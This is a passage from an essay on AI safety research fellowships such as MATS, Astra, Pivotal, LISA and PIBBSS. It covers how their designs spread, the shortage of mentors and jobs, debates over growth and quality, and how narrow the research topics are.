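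MATS had 17 mentors by winter 2022–23, so the organizer's estimate was already slightly too low. It may still have been a fair description of the problem at the time. If MATS was using nearly everyone who could mentor, a rival program would have had to share mentors with MATS.

The supply of mentors then grew quickly. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in summer 2026, and that reviewing them took 30 advisers. Much of the growth seems to have come from the moderately experienced researchers Akash had in mind, some of whom MATS had trained. Kidd said that many MATS fellows had mentored for AI Safety Camp or SPAR during the program or soon after their extension. MATS was therefore helping to train the mentors other programs needed.

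Kidd still calls mentoring the field's main bottleneck, even though MATS turns away most of the people who offer to mentor. He presumably means that mentors experienced enough for MATS are scarce. But he also recommends many of those it can't take to other programs, so by 2026 a shortage of mentors was no longer a strong reason to expect a second program to fail.

Akash also guessed that within five years an entirely different program might dominate, or that MATS might still dominate but look "extremely different". MATS remains the largest independent full-time fellowship and has changed a great deal, though its mentors still choose their fellows.

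### Astra and MATS in the same winter

In autumn 2023, Constellation announced the Astra Fellowship for the same winter and city as MATS, providing the first direct test of this question. Readers asked how to choose between the two programs, and someone evidently from MATS replied with a detailed comparison.

| | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Astra, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 63 | About 20 planned |
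| Main program | 10 weeks | 12 weeks, with flexible dates |
| Housing | Provided | Covered |
| AI governance mentors | None | Several |
| Mentors from Open Philanthropy | None | At least three |
| Extension | Four months | None announced |
| Earlier full-scale cohorts | Three | None |

The reply recommended Astra to people interested in governance, AI ethics or broad questions about how AI will develop, and to anyone who wanted to work with ARC Evals, now METR. It listed MATS's advantages as a wider range of research, dedicated support staff, a large alumni network and more emphasis on training fellows to lead research themselves.

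Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans mentored in both MATS and Constellation's program. Hubinger had been the only mentor in the MATS trial, and MATS was developing its research management system with Perez's fellows that autumn. Constellation could therefore have learned how MATS worked from these mentors, without anyone setting out to study it.

Most of the other advisers were different, so the organizers had found enough mentors for more than one program, but they hadn't covered the whole field. One reader said the range of subjects was narrower than expected, and Constellation replied that it might add a few advisers and asked which subjects people wanted. Other readers said that most of the advisers seemed to work on interpretability or on testing models, or to share the outlook of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. They asked for agent foundations,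 the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason.

Astra's announcement listed most of the features an outsider could see in MATS: named mentors, about three months in Berkeley, a stipend and housing. It didn't mention research managers or an extension, which were less visible and would have needed more staff. This is consistent with Constellation having borrowed the outline of MATS and designed the rest itself.

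However, Constellation announced a second program at the same time, for about 20 visiting researchers who already had their own projects. It started on the same day as Astra, lasted just under eight weeks and also covered housing and travel. MATS had no similar program. Constellation may simply have been looking for good ways to fill its office that winter, and a mentored fellowship is an obvious choice for a building full of senior researchers. The mentors and the matching stipend still make some influence from MATS likely, but Constellation's offer of housing in Berkeley for a few months is weak evidence of it.

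Open Philanthropy's staff were also closer to Astra than to MATS that winter. Three of its employees, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, mentored for Astra. They were therefore helping to run Constellation's program, even if Open Philanthropy never told Constellation what to build.

### LISA, a building shared by several programs

The connections in London are easier to trace, because several programs work from the same office. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists a six-person team that includes Kidd and Christian Smith, the other leader of MATS. The office opened in September 2023, around the time Kidd had thought a London clone might start to make sense. LISA has since listed LASR Labs, MATS, PIBBSS and Pivotal among the programs it houses, along with ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering.

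LISA's founders planned to use their experience choosing MATS mentors and fellows to decide who could have a desk in its office. They also planned their own research fellowships for people who had shown promise at MATS, at Astra or in a doctorate. They were spreading a professional norm that a few months at MATS or Astra could count as a credential alongside a PhD.

Callum McDougall's career links MATS, LISA and LASR Labs. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda says that McDougall worked from LISA while he was a MATS fellow. McDougall then joined LISA's advisory board, and LASR Labs now lists him among its current and past supervisors, identifying him as a Google DeepMind researcher. Someone with this history can tell LASR Labs how MATS handles a struggling project, even if the two organizations never arrange to share methods.

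Sharing a building also makes programs alike without any imitation. LISA provides desks, lunches, dinners and talks by well-known researchers, and helps with immigration and accommodation. If LASR Labs and Pivotal both offer food and guest speakers, that may just be because LISA provides them to both. Sharing a funder has the same effect, and Open Philanthropy pays for the office as well as several of its tenants (Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records the grant). Only features that each program has to arrange for itself, such as how it matches fellows with mentors, can provide much evidence of whether programs copied one another.

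### Kidd's advice and grants

Kidd has had more chances than anyone else to spread the MATS design. MATS's staff page lists him as an adviser to Pivotal, to the incubator Catalyze Impact, to AI Safety ANZ in Australia and New Zealand, and to BASE, a fellowship for Black researchers in AI safety and ethics. He also told Haimes that he had helped the organizers who took over SPAR. He sees helping other programs as part of MATS's job, and wants MATS alumni to staff them.

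Kidd's advice could have mattered most at Pivotal. If he was already advising Pivotal when it switched to named mentors in 2025, he may well have recommended the change. But Pivotal had its own reason for switching, that experienced people scope projects better. It had also run several cohorts under its earlier design, so even if the idea came from MATS, Pivotal had enough experience to judge whether it would be an improvement.

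Kidd also gives money to other programs as a regrantor for Manifund, which lets selected people decide how to spend part of its funds. The sums are small. At one point Kidd had $60,000 left to give away, about the cost of two MATS fellows by the program's 2023 estimate.

Of Kidd's grants to other fellowships, the one he explained most fully went to PIBBSS, which he encouraged to stay different from MATS. He gave it $25,000, the minimum it was asking for, largely because it supported speculative research that existing institutions neglected. He thought MATS was far from ideal for training people who bridge theory and experiment and sometimes open up new areas of research. He argued that they need 12 to 24 months. MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, and it chose people to fit its mentors' existing interests. He worried most that PIBBSS might be moving toward mainstream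 interpretability, and he urged it to "embrace the weird".

But Kidd also wanted PIBBSS to publish its methods for selecting applicants and research, and to ask for criticism, as MATS had done. If PIBBSS followed his advice, the two programs would make decisions in more similar ways but still fund different research. Kidd objected to PIBBSS moving into a subject that MATS already covered well, so as a grantmaker he did not only want more programs like MATS.

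The field is so small that the people best able to judge a new program often already have a connection to it. In another of his grants, Kidd paid the whole cost of an AI Safety ANZ project, partly because he thought he knew Australian talent better than other funders did. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to the organization.

### Alumni, staff and published lessons

Athena is the clearest case of a MATS participant starting a mentoring program. Claire Short founded it to mentor women in AI safety research, and MATS lists it among the organizations its alumni have co-founded. Short has since become a research manager at MATS, and Kidd said in early 2026 that he didn't think Athena was still running. A former fellow may copy a program's design but be unable to keep the new program going, especially without the staff and money that MATS has.

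People also bring ideas to MATS from elsewhere. Its staff page lists about 30 research managers, six of whom mention earlier involvement in another program that pairs people with a mentor or research lead. One was a fellow at GovAI, another mentored for SPAR, and the other four, including Short, had attended or worked for AI Safety Camp. The rest came mostly from universities, technology companies and government, so they probably arrived without fixed ideas about how a safety fellowship should work and learned MATS's practices on the job. They may take those practices with them when they leave.

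MATS's board members also have ties to other AI safety organizations. One directs AI grants at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded IAPS, which runs its own policy fellowship. Another sits on LISA's board and chairs BlueDot, the course provider. A third, Shlegeris, was one of the mentors MATS and Astra shared in 2024.

A founder with none of these contacts could still learn a lot by reading. Rocket and colleagues reviewed the winter 2023–24 program, explaining each part of MATS, how well it worked and the reasons for the latest changes. They include failures, such as the discussion groups that fellows stopped attending. Someone starting a fellowship could use the review as a manual and avoid some of MATS's mistakes. ERA also planned to publish lessons from its fellowship in 2023.

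These documents make copying easy, but they came out too late to have influenced Astra's original design. Constellation closed applications for Astra's first cohort in November 2023, before that winter's MATS program began. If Constellation knew MATS's stipend for that winter, it must have learned it from people or from MATS's advertising.

### Copying MATS, or sharing its assumptions?

When two programs share a feature, it can be hard to tell whether organizers copied it because they didn't know what works or chose it because they had worked together and think alike. One clue is whether outsiders could have seen the feature. Anyone could look up MATS's length, pay and mentors on its website. How a research manager runs a weekly check-in, or which mentors neglect their fellows, is harder to find out, so that knowledge is more likely to spread through staff and advisers.

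Astra's stipend looks like a case of copying under uncertainty. Constellation had never run this kind of fellowship, and MATS's rate was a sensible guide to what applicants would accept. Kidd told Haimes that even after years of studying its results, MATS still found it hard to know what would have happened without the program. Organizers who can't measure what a design achieves may reasonably choose one that applicants and funders already trust.

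Pivotal's research managers are a better example of a shared professional norm. Tilman Räuker had been a research manager at ERA before helping to lead Pivotal, so he didn't need MATS's example to think a fellowship should have research managers. MATS and Astra shared coding scores and references, which their staff must have agreed to do, so this was cooperation rather than imitation or a shared norm.

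Organizers also share beliefs that lead them to similar designs. Kidd believes that working in person is far better for new researchers, and that meeting people in Berkeley or London gives them knowledge nobody publishes. Pivotal gave much the same reason for moving to London. At least five of MATS's research managers have taken or taught BlueDot's courses, and MATS's first participants came from an early version of one of them. Courses on AI risk may help explain why programs study similar problems, but they don't teach anyone how to run a fellowship, so they can't explain why so many programs last ten to thirteen weeks.

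Personal connections probably explain more of the later programs' resemblance to MATS than copying by strangers does. Pivotal, SPAR and Astra all had direct access to people who knew MATS well. Fellowships whose founders knew MATS only from its website are harder to find, though such founders would also leave less evidence.

### Could separate organizers have arrived at three months?

Copying would matter much less if any sensible organizer would have arrived at the same design. Suppose someone in 2021 wanted to give students their first research experience. Students are free for about three months in summer. Senior researchers can spare perhaps an hour a week, so each can take only a few students, and someone else has to handle daily problems. Most of the researchers live in Berkeley or near London, so students from elsewhere need housing. They also need a stipend to replace a summer's income.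 An organizer who met these needs would have most of the MATS design without copying it.

The history supports this argument, since Stanford's summer program already lasted 10 weeks in 2021, and GovAI was running three-month fellowships when MATS held its first full-scale cohort. Universities still choose similar lengths. The Chicago School of Existential Risk, for example, offers undergraduates and graduate students 12 weeks of full-time, in-person research.

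The early programs were in contact with one another, however. Stanford had offers of help from Oxford, the Swiss program took its wording from Stanford, and in 2022 the Stanford, Swiss and Cambridge organizers surveyed their fellows together. Several programs chose to run for about ten weeks, but because they were in contact, this is weaker evidence that the length had a practical cause. It still shows that the format didn't have to come from MATS.

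The university summer break explains the length of the early programs better than that of the current ones. MATS ran its autumn 2026 cohort during term. LASR Labs ran its 2026 summer program from 20 July to 16 October, so a student with autumn classes would have had to miss some of them, and its next program runs from January to April. Neither organization's program got longer when it moved outside the summer break, though both could have if the break had been the only thing keeping them short. LASR Labs kept its 13 weeks, and the MATS autumn cohort was shorter than the summer one.

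A program's own calendar may now have the same effect. MATS runs three cohorts a year, which leaves about 17 weeks for each, including turnover between cohorts. If its cohorts lasted five months, MATS would have to drop one or house two at once. Astra's five-month program fits twice into a year. A program length that started with the student summer can therefore last because an organization has built its staffing and housing around it.

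Mentors' limited time explains the weekly meetings and research managers better than it explains the exact number of weeks. An hour a week is easier to promise for one season than for a year, and most mentors take that time from their own projects. Companies can more easily run longer programs because they can count mentoring as part of an employee's job. Anthropic's main program lasts four months and OpenAI's nearly five, which fits this explanation. But Astra also lasts about five months, and its mentors come from many organizations. Mentors will evidently commit for longer if a program asks them to, at least when the fellows are more experienced.

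The time needed for a paper explains even less. LASR Labs teams finish one in the 12 weeks they are given. At MATS, 10 weeks is typically too short, and most fellows go on to an extension. A program planned around finishing a paper could last 13 weeks for a team with a ready-made project, or most of a year for one person with a new idea, so its length would depend on the project and team chosen first.

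Visas have had more influence on where programs are than on how long they last. Fox and colleagues say that several programs bring cohorts to London partly because Britain's immigration rules are easier on visiting researchers than America's. They also mention people who can't leave Britain because of a partner or family. These are good reasons to open a London program regardless of MATS, but they apply equally to a program of six weeks or six months.

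Paying for housing gives organizers a reason to keep programs short, since every extra week adds another week's rent. Astra covered housing when the program lasted three months, but doesn't list it now that the program lasts five. Constellation, which runs Astra, may have dropped housing to afford the longer program, though it has also raised the stipend. MATS still houses its fellows and has kept its main program to three months.

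### What the unusual programs show

Practical limits left organizers with choices. The MIRI summer fellowship lasted about three weeks, and Constellation had helped run a month-long research program before it started Astra. SPAR cut the cost of housing and stipends by going online and part-time. All of these organizers knew that mentors were busy and Berkeley was expensive, yet they designed very different programs. The limits ruled out a few designs, such as years of free housing for hundreds of beginners, but they don't explain why so many organizers chose the same design from those that remained.

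Constraints such as visa rules and summer breaks explain even less about the details that spread later. They would not make Pivotal switch to named mentors, or lead MATS and Astra to accept the same coding test. Advice, shared staff and imitation are more plausible explanations. Three months with a mentor, by contrast, was a natural choice that several groups had made before MATS, and later founders could have taken it from any of them.

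Biosecurity is a newer test, because AI programs have brought their format to a different kind of work. Pivotal copied its own design for its biodefense fellows, keeping the nine weeks and outside mentors, with up to two more months for strong projects. Yet work on protective equipment need not take the same time as a study of a language model.

Pivotal also wondered whether it could find enough mentors for large cohorts in future, because the biodefense field is very small. The MATS organizer had the same worry in 2022. In autumn 2026, a few weeks after Pivotal's biodefense fellowship began, MATS opened its own biosecurity track, so two programs are again looking for mentors in a field that has few of them.

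## What are the benefits and costs of many similar programs?

When two programs recruit biosecurity mentors at the same time, each mentor gets more requests and each applicant gets a second chance at a place. The same trade-off exists across the field. People who run fellowships tend to stress the extra chances, while their critics ask who will supervise and employ the additional fellows.

### More places, in more cities

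People on the MATS waiting list for summer 2026 could also apply to Pivotal, LASR Labs or Astra. If MATS had been the only fellowship, they would have had to wait for its next round.

However, most of the extra places are in cheaper formats, and each probably produces less research. In a discussion with critics under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd said that SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS, but he would bet that the average SPAR participant's research had significantly less impact.

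The newer programs also reach people who can't get to Berkeley. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* lists two mentors from Redwood Research and one from FAR AI, both Berkeley organizations, so someone without an American visa can still work with them. ARENA, the engineering bootcamp in London, pays for travel, visas and accommodation, according to Larkin. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, has drawn participants from more than 26 countries. But people who need to be paid and can't leave home still have few options, since most remote programs are unpaid.

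Some people don't fit MATS even if they live in the right city. One reader of Kidd's post had come to AI late, had no doctorate or coding skills, and wanted to spend the time thinking and writing until they found a thesis. Most MATS mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. PIBBSS would probably have suited this person better. This is a good argument for having several programs, as long as they differ.

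### If a program closes

Programs have already stood in for one another, as in 2021, when the Swiss program took students from others that were full.

These programs can also run out of money quickly. In 2025, Apart Research appealed for urgent support because its funding was due to end that June. It raised about $135,000 on Manifund, including $100,000 from the researcher Richard Ngo and $10,000 from Kidd. Another donor, Gavin Leech, wrote that three of four comparable groups were struggling too. Apart survived and was running another hackathon in November 2026. If it had closed, people who wanted to try research for the first time could have gone to SPAR or AI Safety Camp, though perhaps not in the same numbers.

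Having many programs gives much less protection against the loss of a funder, because Coefficient Giving supports both MATS and its closest alternatives. If Coefficient Giving left the field, all of these programs would lose funding at the same time.

### What competition has changed

Competition has probably made fellowships better for fellows. MATS raised its stipend after Astra's overtook it, and Pivotal shortened its application form. But donors pay for the higher stipends, and may get the same fellows doing the same research for more money.

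Competition over the quality of training is harder to find. Applicants can easily compare stipends, but no program has published results showing whether its fellows learn more than another program's. Until one does, most applicants will choose between offers based on reputation and pay.

Kidd wrote that he wouldn't worry if the number of organizations like MATS doubled, because there was enough money and plenty of room to specialize, although filling a gap might be better. One of his readers thought a founder should look for work that others neglect instead of starting the fifth company that evaluates AI models. PIBBSS and the Generator Residency meet that standard more easily than another three-month technical fellowship in London would.

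### Who will supervise everyone?

In 2026, MATS Research published the most direct evidence on the mentor shortage. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and warns that he did fewer interviews about governance. MATS also has a stake in the findings because it trains people these organizations might hire.

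The interviewees described a bottleneck that money alone doesn't remove. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organizations with money to hire still hold back. They look for people who need little guidance, and they trust a reference from a known colleague more than a publication or an interview. (Some larger organizations had time to supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.)

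A MATS organizer described a different shortage in 2022, when the field supposedly had only about 15 suitable mentors. MATS accepted 27% of the researchers who applied to mentor in winter 2026, so it has no trouble finding volunteers. But a mentor gives a fellow an hour or two a week for one season, while an employer has to manage a new researcher for years. More fellowships can therefore make the employers' problem worse by sending them more promising junior researchers than they have time to train.

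Fellowships also help solve it, but slowly. They let employers watch a candidate work for months before hiring, and some former fellows, such as Nina Panickssery, become mentors themselves.

The study makes six recommendations, and existing programs have already tried versions of several.

| Recommendation | Reason | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe candidates for longer | Three months may not show who can work without close supervision | MATS extension; Astra's five months |
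| Offer four-week work trials | Employers could screen four to five times as many people | None among the main fellowships |
| Standardize mentors' evaluations | Employers could compare taste, speed, communication and independence | MATS collects mentor ratings |
| Give fellows large shared codebases | Companies need people who can work in complex existing software | None known |
| Place policy fellows in real policy work | Much knowledge of government comes only from experience | Horizon; GovAI's applied track |
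| Teach a broad view of AI strategy | Researchers should know which dangers their work addresses | MATS discussion groups |

The study acknowledges a tension between long placements and short trials, because they serve different purposes. A long placement shows whether someone can direct their own research, while a short trial produces little research and shows only whether they fit one organization.

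Standardized evaluations seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, since mentors already know the answers and could fill out the form in perhaps an hour. Mentors would need to be candid, though, because if they all gave every fellow top marks, employers would soon ignore the form, as they already ignore professors who call all their students brilliant. The strategy recommendation has the worst record, since MATS has repeatedly tried to teach strategy and fellows have shown little interest.

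The interviewees expected that within two to five years automation would reduce demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work, while demand for judgment about what to research would rise. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. If that forecast is right, a fellowship that mostly teaches people to run experiments on a mentor's idea is preparing them for a shrinking number of jobs. One reader asked how well MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up, and was told that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that employers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, increasingly with excellent research judgment as well.

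### Too many researchers and too few managers

Christopher Clay, who also compiled the data on 647 fellows, argued in 2025 that the field trains the wrong mix of people. Clay had finished a selective pre-university program and spent six months applying to fellowships without success. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with people across the field, Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise and dealing with the media.

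Clay's explanation is a feedback loop. Newcomers see research fellowships as the recognized way into the field, so they compete for them even if they would be better at something else. Those who are accepted gain a credential that also shows commitment to AI safety. Employers then favor them for management and policy jobs, which makes the fellowships look even more like the way into the field. Clay suggested that someone in the 94th percentile for research but the 99th for government work might miss out on a fellowship and leave the field.

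To illustrate the last step, Clay compared two candidates for a senior management job. One had done MATS, become a researcher and then moved into managing research. The other had an MBA and years of experience managing people at a technology company, and had discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would see the first as more committed, even if the second had put a lot of spare time into the cause.

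A reader with a lot of hiring experience would also have picked the first candidate, but for another reason. The reader wrote that a technical person can learn to manage adequately, but a manager can't be taught enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organization until all of them dropped out. The first reader added that the field already puts considerable effort into training people for government. These objections are strong for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but they matter less for a conference organizer or a press officer.

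In 2026, Kairos and Constellation estimated that there were about 300 training places for non-research work and 2,000 to 2,500 for researchers. They also estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the training places are divided in roughly the same proportion as the jobs.

Their evidence from hiring is more persuasive. Organizations told them that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only zero to five qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people apply. They think an experienced outsider can do jobs such as finance and law, but that program management and similar roles require someone who knows the field well. Research fellowships rarely fill these roles. Kairos and Constellation estimated that the existing routes for people who want to build up the field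 led to only five or ten hires a year.

They said only that these people are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. Employers may also be making them harder to find than necessary. If hundreds of people apply and almost none count as qualified, an employer could hire a good manager and spend two months teaching them about AI safety. The Generator Residency takes the opposite approach and tries to supply such people by giving committed newcomers some experience of running things.

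### Will there be jobs, and will they be in safety?

Critics worried about growth when MATS was still small. Kidd answered three of their concerns in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023): that programs were producing more researchers than the field could employ, that these researchers would adopt their mentors' opinions uncritically, and that some would end up making AI more capable.

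Kidd replied that former fellows were creating some jobs themselves. Three had already started organizations or teams that were hiring, including Apollo Research, and he expected more employers and funders to enter the field. He also counted a return to university or industry as a success if the person did more safety work there or gained skills for a later safety job.

He was right about the new employers. By 2025 about 10% of MATS alumni had founded something, according to Kidd, which would be roughly 45 people. But jobs remained scarce, and in late 2025 employers said they still couldn't take on many juniors. Most earlier MATS alumni eventually found a place in the field. The risk of not finding one is greater for people leaving less selective programs, whose careers nobody has followed as closely.

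On capabilities, Kidd argued that most MATS fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid less than an industry internship and asked hard questions about safety in its application, to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in AI. He estimated that one additional safety researcher would offset five to ten additional capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers worked on things he considered pointless, such as image generation. He therefore thought MATS would do more good than harm even if each cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he considered very unlikely.

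The actual figure seems to have been close to the bottom of that range. In 2025, Kidd said that about 2% of alumni were doing capabilities work at frontier labs, which would be about nine people out of some 450, or roughly one per cohort. By his exchange rate, nine typical capabilities researchers would cancel out the work of only one or two safety researchers. But the rate was a guess about the typical capabilities researcher, and somebody at a frontier lab may speed up AI far more than somebody improving an image generator. On the other hand, some of the nine would surely have taken such jobs without MATS.

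One commenter on Kidd's 2025 post described how recruitment can backfire. The commenter had helped at workshops that recruited for MIRI from 2018 to 2020, and said the participant they most clearly affected arrived uninterested in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later left an unrelated job to do capabilities research at OpenAI.

Low pay also protects the field less than it did in 2023, because Anthropic's fellowship now pays far more than MATS and includes tracks outside safety. This gives people who care mostly about money or an AI career a good reason to apply. Another commenter asked why scarce charitable money should train recruits for extremely rich companies. Kidd's figures imply that about 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. People in this debate disagree about whether safety teams at those companies reduce the danger from AI, and the case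 for using donations this way depends mainly on that question.

### Has growth lowered the standard?

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure wrote the harshest criticism in the comments on Kidd's 2025 post. He thought the typical MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that half of recent participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. He also thought growth attracts people who learn to look good to selectors, which makes everyone harder to judge.

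Kidd disagreed in part. He replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. He agreed that many mentors now cared more about carrying out research well than about strategy, but thought this was good.

Kidd's evidence doesn't settle the argument. A lower acceptance rate can result from more applications, many of them from people who apply repeatedly or to several programs, and Habryka pointed out that his own theory also predicts a lower rate. Coding scores predict poorly which fellows do well. Mentors' ratings are more relevant, but mentors want different things, and the mix of mentors has changed.

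Someone who took part in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts gave a more moderate account. The later cohort had fewer outstanding people, but also fewer who were very weak. Some members had apparently never thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. One would expect this once a program has admitted many of the people who had cared about the subject for years.

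Kidd's general answer to the worry about dilution is that programs can admit many people to introductory courses and select strictly later. A reader replied that strict selection takes skilled people's time and causes them to overlook good candidates. The reader is right about the time at least, since MATS mentors still have to look closely at several applicants for every offer.

### Kidd's case for more founders

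In the post itself, Kidd argued that the field should grow faster and that it lacked people to start organizations. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications to be a fellow by 1.8, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 1.25. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but at 1.25 a year it would grow only about sixfold.

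Kidd blamed status as well as money. He wrote that researchers got more prestige, pay and access to good offices than people who built organizations, and that the caution that makes people worry about AI doesn't often go with wanting to start companies. He proposed more interviews with founders, more incubators and calls for proposals aimed at new organizations. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest as a founder, and that many of his claims needed better evidence.

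Neel Nanda was wary of encouraging junior people to start organizations. Founders constantly have to make hard judgments without a mentor, and often without clear feedback, and Nanda could think of few successful organizations in the field that lacked an experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that Nanda himself had little mentoring experience when MATS first recruited him, and had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. That is a good argument for taking a chance on new mentors, but a struggling organization can waste several people's work for years, while a struggling mentor affects a few fellows for a season.

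Another reader questioned the comparison with technology startups. An investor can lose only the money invested, so it makes sense to back many risky companies in the hope of one huge success. An AI safety organization can also do harm, for example by helping to build dangerous systems, which makes backing many risky ones much less attractive. Kidd thought serious harm was unlikely for most new organizations. He knew of about 150 organizations that promoted safety and two companies with roots in AI safety that sold training data or environments to AI developers. Habryka expected many more such companies within a year or two.

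Founders have gained a good deal of support since then. MATS has a founding track and a residency, and Larkin's November list includes a week-long incubator run by BlueDot. But in April 2026, Kairos and Constellation still named founders among the hardest people to find, which fits Kidd's diagnosis. The programs are too new to show whether training produces good founders or mainly attracts people who would have started organizations anyway.

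### Are fellows all studying the same things?

Programs that share mentors may make the same mistakes. If most fellowships teach one approach and it fails, the field will have trained hundreds of people in it. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for research jobs in AI safety, examined the range of topics that fellowships cover. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each with its research themes. Garg sees each project as a senior researcher's bet about what is worth a newcomer's time.

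This kind of count measures what mentors offer, which may differ from what fellows end up doing. The result also depends on how one counts projects that fit several themes and weights programs of different sizes. One SPAR project, on detecting deception from a model's internal signals, is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. SPAR also lists so many part-time projects that they could easily outweigh full-time work at MATS in a simple total. The count covers only four programs and leaves out LASR Labs, ERA, Astra and the company fellowships.

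Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior, is the topic most likely to be overrepresented. In 2024, Rocket and colleagues announced that MATS would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and support governance mentors. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd later described MATS's technical research as about half basic, including interpretability, and half applied, such as methods for overseeing AI systems. Pivotal's mentors have offered an even wider range of topics, from legal tests for AI systems to the strategies of middle-sized countries.

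Research can also change direction while keeping the same label. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now picked problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Its members include Nanda, who mentors at MATS, and Callum McDougall, who has supervised at LASR Labs. When such a team changes direction, fellows in two programs may change topic with it. That is useful if the team is right, but it means the programs are less independent than their separate names suggest.

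MATS tries to counter this by choosing some mentors for variety and including people with opposing views on the committee that selects mentors. One critic still accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd said the critic was referring to two people, whose research he considered important, and that the committee had found the decision difficult.

The short format may narrow research more than the choice of mentors does. A MATS mentor at a recent poster session thought most projects were fairly shallow, and partly blamed incentives, because a fellow looking for a job needs something to show for three months. The mentor had spent most of a 2017 internship sitting and thinking about AI safety, and had produced a few blog posts. For the next MATS cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same.
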